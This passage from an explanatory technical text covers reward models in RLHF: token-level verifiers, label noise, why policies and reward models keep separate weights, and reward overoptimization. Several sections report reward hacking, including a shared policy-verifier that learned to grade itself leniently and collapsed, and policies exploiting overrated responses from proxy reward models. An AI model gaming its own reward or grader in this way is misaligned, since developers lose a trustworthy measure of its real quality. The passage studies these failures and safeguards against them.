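where $v_t$ is the score after token $t$, and $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, made a negligible difference.

Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores have a fixed zero and a fixed scale. Adding 5 to all of them would greatly increase the loss. For every problem, a score of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that the solution is correct.

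On the test problems, the system used best-of-N sampling with 100 solutions per problem. The generator and verifier, with 6 billion parameters each, together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to making the model about 30 times larger. But generating and scoring 100 solutions with the smaller models takes roughly seven times as much computation as generating one with the larger model. The verifier also didn't help when the training set was small.

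Cobbe and colleagues used two networks to avoid overfitting the generator, but the verifier could overfit too, because it is trained on 100 solutions to each problem. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A verifier that scores only the finished solution can learn that solutions to this problem are correct if they end with the answer 80, which doesn't help with new problems. A verifier that scores every token has to use other signs of whether a solution will succeed, because the final answer usually hasn't appeared halfway through. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this is why token-level scoring eventually outperformed a single final score.

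### Reward models as value functions

A score halfway through a solution is a prediction about text that the generator has not written yet. Suppose 100 solutions share the same opening, and 30 of them go on to reach the correct answer. The score that minimizes the squared error at the end of that opening is 0.3. In general, the best score at each token is the expected final reward given the text so far, which is what PPO's value model predicts. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, write it for right-or-wrong rewards as

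$$V(s_t) = P(R = 1 \mid s_t; \pi)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the response up to token $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy that writes the rest. The value depends on the policy as well as the text. The same opening is worth more if a stronger model is going to finish the solution.

Reward models trained on comparisons usually get no training signal before the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how well such models could tell which of two responses was better from the first half of each. Seven standard reward models got between 48% and 60% right, where guessing would get 50%. Nikulkov then added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

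$$0.01\sum_{k<K}(r_k-\bar r_K)^2 + 0.1\sum_{k<K}(r_k-\bar r_{k+1})^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the score after token $k$, and $K$ is the last token. A bar marks a score that training treats as a fixed target, so the final score does not shift towards the earlier scores. One term pulls every score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the next token's score. These are the two standard ways to train a value model, except that the reward model's own final score replaces the observed reward.

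When scoring only half of each response, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B improved in accuracy from 51.1% to 84.7%, while one based on Qwen3 1.7B improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, the response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

Accuracy on complete responses barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5% for the Llama model, so the extra terms do little for a developer who only needs a final score. Cobbe and colleagues did get better final scores from token-level training, perhaps because their verifier had only 7,500 different problems to learn from and was more prone to overfitting.

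In PPO, one frozen model can serve as both the reward model and the value model. In Nikulkov's experiment, this cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the policy, which still had its own weights, reached similar scores.

Labels based only on the outcome are a noisy way to learn values. If a solution has five good steps and then an arithmetic slip, every token is labeled 0, including those in the good steps. Manvi and colleagues argue that the value model has to infer both the correct answer and what the policy will do next, which is very hard from one unfinished solution. Their method also gives the model several other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards. The model's predictions improved with more attempts, and policies trained with those predictions improved faster.

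The value model must not see the attempt it is scoring. When Manvi and colleagues included that attempt and its reward, the training loss fell to zero because the model could copy the reward. A model that does this predicts the exact reward at every token, so the advantage is always zero and the policy has nothing to learn from.

### What the labels leave out

A reward model learns the preferences in its labels, even if they are wrong. Ordinary labels have subtle faults, but Malik and colleagues deliberately reversed preferences in some of their training data. One of the resulting models scored 6.1 on their benchmark, where random guessing would score about 25.

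When the labels depend only on the final answer, a solution with bad reasoning is labeled correct if its answer is right. For example, a solution that guesses that Brad gets 20 dollars and then subtracts gets the same label as one that divides 100 into five equal parts. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their data contained such cases. A verifier can sometimes do better than its labels. In one of their examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer, but this was one of only five hand-picked examples, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

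More detailed labels seem to help. ProcessBench tests how well models find errors in the steps of mathematical solutions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Nikulkov's method, which uses only final answers, scored 44.9, slightly ahead of other methods with the same restriction. A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, though it was also nine times larger and started from a base model specialized in maths.

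The problem with comparisons is that people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one true quality, that each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and that the differences between these biases follow the same random distribution for every comparison. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a correct answer.

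But suppose that 60% of people want a short summary of the beach post and 40% want a detailed one. The loss is lowest when the short summary scores 0.41 higher, since $\sigma(0.41) = 0.60$. The gap would be the same if every annotator found the choice difficult and chose the short one 60% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so these cases would look the same in their data. A policy trained on the scores would learn to write short summaries for everyone.

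Disagreement between annotators also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. When two annotators agree 73% of the time, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators.

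Some preferences don't fit on a single scale. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences can change during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and even form cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices.

The instructions to annotators also matter. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluation. It also told them to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging as a result, which would help explain why InstructGPT sometimes responded to a simple question by saying that there was no single answer.

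## Why the policy and the reward model have separate weights

Developers rarely use one network both to write responses and to score them when they train the policy on the scores, though they could do so by adding a reward head to the policy. They keep the two separate because joint training tends to overfit, policy updates would change the scores, the best size may differ for a scorer and a policy, and a fixed scorer is easier to check and reuse. Of these reasons, only the need to keep scores fixed during training strictly requires any separation, and developers can meet that need while the two models share most of their weights.

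### Too few labels, too many passes

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI first tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model. They had good reason to expect this to work, since reinforcement learning might teach the network something that also helped it score text, and a reward model that improved along with the policy would be harder to exploit. The two models could also share a forward pass. After several failed attempts, they trained two separate networks that started from the same language model.

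"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" attributes the failure of a shared network to an imbalance in the data. There were at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model but 2 million sampled responses for the policy. With the paper's summarization settings, one pass over the labels takes 1,875 updates, while training the policy takes about 15,600. If a shared network makes only one pass over the labels, nearly 90% of its updates train the policy, and its scoring can deteriorate during those updates. Matching every policy update with a reward update would take more than eight passes over the labels, and the reward model would overfit.

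Cobbe and colleagues worried about the opposite, that joint training would overfit the generator and make its solutions less varied. When they trained the generator for up to 100 passes over the data, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. A generator that has seen the same solutions many times becomes overconfident and produces fewer alternatives, so its samples are less likely to include a correct solution for the verifier to pick out.

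Cobbe and colleagues set a limit of two passes over the human-written solutions. A combined network would have far exceeded that limit, because the verifier's training repeated those solutions about 100 times. But a developer could repeat them less often, and Cobbe and colleagues say it should be possible in principle to combine the models.

Joint training can also damage the policy more directly. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own weights so that its updates could not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. A new reward head would send similar gradients into any layers it shared with the policy.

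These problems depend on the data and the training schedule. If a program can check every sampled solution, for example, each sample comes with a label, and the imbalance that kept Ziegler and colleagues from sharing weights between the two models disappears.

### Keeping the scores fixed while the policy changes

Suppose the policy and the reward head share a network, and the head's weights are still $w = (0.4, -0.1, 0.6)$. The first summary of the beach post has the hidden state $(1, -2, 0.5)$ and scores 0.9. A policy update then changes the shared layers, and the same summary now has the hidden state $(1.5, -2, 0.5)$. Its score becomes

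$$0.4(1.5) - 0.1(-2) + 0.6(0.5) = 1.1$$

even though the text is the same and no annotator has changed their mind.

Raising every score by 0.2 would do little harm, because PPO and GRPO both compare the reward with an expected or average value. Uneven changes are worse because they can change which summary scores higher. If the same update moved the second summary's hidden state from $(0.5, 1, 1)$ to $(1.75, 1, 1)$, its score would rise from 0.7 to 1.2, overtaking the first summary's.

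PPO treats the score as a constant and adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that received it, without computing how the score depends on the network's weights. These changes in the scores are therefore a side effect, and the scores could go down as easily as up.

This changes if training sends gradients through the score. The derivative of the score with respect to the hidden state is $w$, so training would push the hidden state along $w$, which raises the score. One step of size 1 would move the first summary's hidden state to $(1.4, -2.1, 1.1)$ and its score from 0.9 to 1.43, again without changing a word. The network could then increase its reward either by writing better summaries or by giving the same summaries higher scores. With a separate, frozen reward model, it can increase its reward only by changing what it writes.

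*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model whose training rewarded it for grading itself leniently. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, learned to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. A verifier answered yes or no to whether each response met each requirement on a list, and the reward was based on the share of yes answers. In one version, the policy was also the verifier, and training optimized both roles using the model's own verdicts. The verifier wrote its answers in words and had no linear head, but training could still raise the reward by making "yes" more likely.

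They measured the results on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The policy scored 73.9% before training.

| Verifier | Weights | Training steps | IFEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself, without safeguards | Shared | 400 | 55.1% |
| The initial policy, unchanged | Separate | 200 | 73.8% |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | Shared | 100 | 77.0% |
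| GPT-OSS-20B | Separate | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Separate | 200 | 84.0% |

The runs differ in length, so small differences in their results mean little. But the first two rows differ greatly, and both verifiers started from the same checkpoint. Keeping the verifier's weights separate prevented the collapse. It did not make the verifier better at spotting errors, and the policy learned nothing useful from that verifier. The large gains came from stronger verifiers.

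Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model can work if safeguards keep the verdicts from drifting. Dash and colleagues trained the shared model on examples with known correct verdicts and on its own recent verdicts when repeated votes largely agreed. They also penalized yes votes on responses that had failed at least one requirement. With these safeguards, the shared model improved by about three points, well short of the gains with the separate GPT-OSS models.

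Gradients can also pass from a separate scorer into the policy. This is normally difficult because the policy samples discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through the sampling step. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a policy that generates text by gradually refining a continuous state. A learned critic predicts the final reward from that state, and the gradient of the prediction gives the direction in which the policy should change the state. After each policy update, training refits the critic's head on new responses that the task's verifier has checked and leaves most of the critic frozen. The policy cannot raise its scores by changing the critic's weights, but it may reach states that the critic scores too highly. Refitting the head on checked responses should help correct this.

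### Size and memory

Separate networks can have different sizes. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had only 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues thought a 175-billion-parameter reward model might predict preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. It would also have required much more compute during PPO. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

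A rough memory estimate shows where the cost comes from. Ouyang and colleagues stored weights in 16 bits, with 32-bit master copies, and trained with the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each weight. If the gradients use 16 bits and the averages 32, each trained weight takes 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes. A frozen weight takes only 2 bytes. A PPO run with four 8-billion-parameter models then needs:

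| Network | During the run | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 128 GB |
| Value model | Trained | 128 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 16 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 16 GB |
| Total | | 288 GB |

This estimate leaves out the memory for activations and for generating text. Merging the reward model into the policy would save 16 GB, less than 6% of the total, while merging the value model would save about 128 GB. With GRPO, which has no value model, the total is 160 GB and the reward model's share rises to 10%. Merging could also save computation, because the policy computes a hidden state for each token as it generates the text, whereas a separate reward model has to process the whole text again.

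On the same assumptions, a 175-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT would have taken 350 GB, and a value model of that size would have taken 2,800 GB. At 6 billion parameters, the two models take 12 GB and 96 GB. Most of the saving therefore came from the value model, which started the run as a copy of the reward model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes using a reward model at least as large as the policy as common practice. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested whether a larger reward model improves the policy. They trained reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks of reasoning, coding and knowledge. With four sampled responses per prompt, it reached 52.3% using the smaller reward model and 53.5% using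 the larger one. With 16 responses, it reached 53.0% and 53.6%.

The larger reward model helped most consistently with reasoning and code, but the policy did clearly better with the smaller one on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted to noise in human preferences.

In another experiment, which kept the reward model at 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. The reward model may have been too weak to help the largest policy much, but larger policies probably also had less room to improve.

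Cobbe and colleagues found that, on maths problems, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution, which a small model can also learn. Together, these results suggest that a larger scorer is often worth having but is seldom the best use of a limited budget. In a fully shared network, the two sizes can't be chosen separately, because enlarging the policy always enlarges the scorer.

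### Reusing and checking a fixed scorer

A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score throughout a run, so developers can compare checkpoints on one scale. They can also use it outside reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT models by reward score. Two of them also spent an hour each looking for a good prompt prefix for the GPT-3 baseline, and the team used the one with the highest reward model scores on validation prompts.

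Freezing the reward model also makes bugs easier to find. Ziegler and colleagues initially collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy in one interleaved system. A bug in any part could break the whole run, and they often had to train the reward model alone to find it. They recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote fluent text, but it learned to produce only sexually explicit content, which annotators had been told to rate very low. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. With a fixed reward model, a developer can score a few known good and bad responses at any time to see whether a fault like this is in the reward model or elsewhere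 in the training code.

With separate weights, a developer can keep the scorer fixed while the policy trains, but doesn't have to. In their interleaved runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed, because a reward model trained only on old responses may misjudge new ones. A developer with a shared network could save a frozen snapshot to use as a fixed scorer, but the snapshot would be a second set of weights.

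### One network that generates and verifies

Cobbe and colleagues cite another 2021 paper, in which Shen and colleagues trained one model both to generate and to rank solutions to maths word problems. That model wrote its solutions as mathematical expressions, while Cobbe and colleagues' models wrote theirs in ordinary language.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model with reinforcement learning to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. In a code generation test, this raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by up to 8.7% over standard reinforcement learning. When the model generated several solutions and chose among them, it gained 7% to 9% both over standard reinforcement learning and over joint training in which the model judged one solution at a time.

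Learning to verify therefore seems to have helped the model solve problems too. The verifier also trained on the current policy's solutions, so it could keep up as the policy improved. Dash and colleagues' unprotected model collapsed despite having the same advantage. Singh and colleagues' model probably avoided this because they used problems whose solutions a program can check, so rating its own solutions too highly would not have increased the policy's reward.

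Reward models can share a network with each other instead of with the policy. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put several reward heads on one network. This ensemble performed about as well as a set of complete reward models and took much less memory and training time. If the shared network is frozen, it doesn't drift during policy training, because the policy's updates don't change its weights.

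### Direct Preference Heads

In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) added a reward head to a language model with 551 million parameters. The hidden state passes through a small extra network before the usual weighted sum. After training, they use the score only for best-of-N sampling. They do not train the policy on the score with reinforcement learning, so the policy cannot change the score later.

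Their preferred loss trains the head on good and bad responses separately. For a preferred response with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(r_w) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-r_w)\right] - \left[\epsilon\log\sigma(r_l) + (1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(-r_l)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when good responses score about 2.2 and bad ones about −2.2. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss fixes the zero point of the scores, midway between good and bad responses.

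Training the head also changes the layers that produce text. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović therefore penalized the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones, and trained the language output on preferences at the same time. They tested the same network on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. It scored 72.7 when they chose the answer with the highest probability and 75.0 when they chose the one with the highest reward. Part of that gain came from WNLI, a small task they had left out of this training. Without it, the scores were 77.0 and 78.6.

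The head could therefore extract useful information that wasn't reflected in the model's own probabilities. But these tasks mostly involve choosing among a few fixed answers, which is much easier than judging open-ended responses from a policy that is still being trained.

### Adapters on one backbone

LoRA adapters let two models share most of their weights without interfering with each other. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) used policies of 70 million to 410 million parameters. Haque and colleagues built each reward model by adding a linear head and a second adapter to the SFT model. For PPO, they merged the first adapter into the base weights and gave the policy a new one. Training was stable in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. PPO improved on the SFT model only when the SFT model was already fluent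 and the reward model scored good text above bad.

This approach can save a lot of memory if the system stores a single frozen backbone and switches adapters as needed. By the estimate above, training the 42 million weights of a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 0.7 GB. Four complete backbones with adapters for the policy, value model and reward model would take about 65 GB, and sharing one backbone reduces the total to about 17 GB. Sharing doesn't reduce computation, because the reward model still needs its own forward pass.

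The policy and the reward model share over 99% of their weights, but PPO changes only the policy's adapter, the value model's adapter and the value head. The shared backbone and the reward model's adapter and head stay frozen, so the same summary gets the same score throughout the run.

Adapters have their own risks. Haque and colleagues found that some software silently marked the policy's adapter as frozen, so the policy never changed even though the run generated responses and computed losses as usual.

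### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reward head at all. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from PPO's objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that best meets this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

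$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one score from another. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

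Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the policy's implicit reward for a response. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02, as in InstructGPT, and the preferred summary is $e^{20}$ times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Its implicit reward is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, the same amount PPO would have subtracted as a KL penalty. If the other summary is $e^{10}$ times less likely under the policy, its implicit reward is −0.2. The gap is 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance that the annotator preferred the first summary.

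In DPO, the policy and the reward share all their weights, so every update changes both. This doesn't cause the kind of collapse that Dash and colleagues found, because training never rewards the policy using its own scores. The labels come from a fixed set of comparisons, and the loss falls only when the implicit rewards fit those labels better. DPO also needs only a policy and a reference model, which for 8-billion-parameter models takes 144 GB of memory instead of 288 GB.

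*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy. In practice, a separate reward model still seems to help. In the paper's main experiment, summaries from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO on the summarization data beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o.

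The experiment then trained a reward model with a linear head on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new pair for DPO. A policy trained on these pairs won 56.1% of the time. A second pass of ordinary DPO over the original comparisons reached only 52.2%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 54.9% to 60.8%.

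The paper explains the gain by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited set of comparisons can train a good scorer more easily than a good policy. The experiment does not show that the scorer's separate weights caused the gain, because the policy also trained on new summaries. Testing that would require ranking the same summaries by DPO's implicit reward.

### When separate weights are necessary

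If a policy is trained on a learned score, its updates should not be able to change how that score is computed. In practice, this means freezing every weight the scorer uses, whether the scorer is a complete second network or an adapter on a shared backbone. Dash and colleagues' safeguards are a partial substitute, but they require examples whose correct verdicts are known, and the result was still worse than with a strong separate verifier.

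If the reward comes from a program, or the labels are fixed as in DPO, one network can serve as both policy and reward model. Separate weights are then optional but convenient, because they let developers choose each model's size, avoid balancing two kinds of training data, and reuse the reward model for other policies. In a standard PPO run that trains all of the policy's weights, a separate frozen reward model adds so little memory that these conveniences usually justify it.

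## What happens when the policy changes and the reward model does not

A frozen reward model always gives the same response to a prompt the same score, but the policy's responses change during training. The reward model was trained on comparisons between responses written by earlier policies, usually the SFT model. Optimization moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses unlike any in those comparisons, which the reward model may badly overrate. True quality can then fall as the score rises, which is called overoptimization.

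### Why the highest score is usually too high

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case, because the policy's weights don't change. Suppose the policy writes N summaries of the beach post, and each score is the summary's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring summary probably has above-average quality, but probably also a large upward error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value.

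Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split. If quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent, normally distributed and average 0, a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

In the example, half of any score is error on average. With 100 summaries, the top score averages about 3.55, but the true quality of the summary that receives it averages about 1.77. A perfect reward model would pick summaries with an average quality of 2.51.

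Errors of this kind waste part of the gain, but they never make extra samples harmful. For quality to fall, some of the errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose that one summary in 1,000 is bad, with a quality of −3, but has some feature that makes the reward model score it above everything else:

| N | Chance of drawing an overrated summary | Winner's average quality without such summaries | Winner's average quality with them |
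|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.59 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −1.05 |

The overrated summaries are too rare to matter at first, but with 1,000 samples they usually win.

Cobbe and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2021. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of maths problems solved rose as they sampled more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up "adversarial" solutions, wrong ones that the verifier scores highly. They usually sampled 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

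An imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error can't, since it leaves the ranking unchanged. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possibilities as N grows: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This is because the outcome depends more and more on the true quality of the highest-scoring responses. If $u$ is a response's position when all the policy's possible responses are ranked by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, best-of-N picks position $u$ with probability density $Nu^{N-1}$, which shifts towards 1 as N grows.

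Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as N increases. This holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. If quality rises, dips and rises again along the ranking, it can also change direction twice as N increases, so a developer who sees a decline can't be certain that it will continue.

### The gold-model experiments of 2022

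To measure overoptimization directly, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

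They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more optimization before quality falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

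With larger proxies, $\beta$ fell smoothly and the gold score peaked higher. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

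Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The formulas describe how well a small proxy reward model imitates a larger gold model from the same GPT-3 family. They do not account for any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may share errors, in which case the gold model would miss some of the proxy's mistakes.

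### What later studies add

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a frozen reward model can mislead the policy even when it was trained on unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's responses. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for those responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses. Strictly, this mismatch begins with the first policy update.

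Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to pin down. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain in true reward is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once that is the data term, letting the policy move further does not raise the limit, and the data term grows very slowly with more comparisons. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data term by only 37%.

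A test of this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It recorded each proxy's highest gold score at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The data therefore clearly support slow growth, but support the exact formula less strongly.

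A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how reliable it stays as the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to pick the better of two stories, then used their verdicts to train policies with online DPO, in which each new pair of responses comes from the current policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the test set than verdict-only judges, but they usually trained worse policies. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, it peaked at 961. The gold judge was also verdict-only, which may have favoured that format, and a smaller test with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

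Overoptimization can also occur without a linear head or a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in policies trained on rubric scores. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which merge the reward model into the policy. That paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

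### What each remedy gives up

Developers can limit how much the policy changes, or they can update the reward model as the policy changes. Updating the reward model makes it less separate from the policy, and how much less depends on the method.

| Remedy | What the reward model receives from the current policy | Source of the preference labels | When the score of a fixed text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
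| KL penalty | Nothing | Original labels | Never |
| Fresh human labels | Responses | People | Between rounds |
| Reweighted old labels | Probabilities of old responses | Original labels | Between stages |
| Synthetic labels | Responses | Original labels, plus agreement among the policy's responses | At retraining |
| Policy's hidden states as input | Hidden states and responses | The reward model's own scores | At every training step |

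The KL penalty keeps the reward model separate from the policy, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can keep the policy from going past the point where the gold score peaks, but finding that point requires something other than the reward model's score.

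Soft best-of-N sampling, a similar safeguard for selection, picks each response with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score, so a response with an inflated score isn't always chosen. With scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\lambda = 5$, the first response is picked 63% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues found that tuning $\lambda$ could avoid the decline, but this requires some measurements of true quality. In tests on robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

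### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

The most direct way to update a reward model is to train it on people's judgments of the current policy's responses. Meta did this for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat model. Annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest models, updated the reward model, and used it to train the next policy. It produced five versions this way.

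Gao and colleagues' formula gives a prediction for the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The extra term, $\beta d \log k$, is the gain from relabelling. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The $\alpha$ term doesn't change, so relabelling does not reduce ordinary random error.

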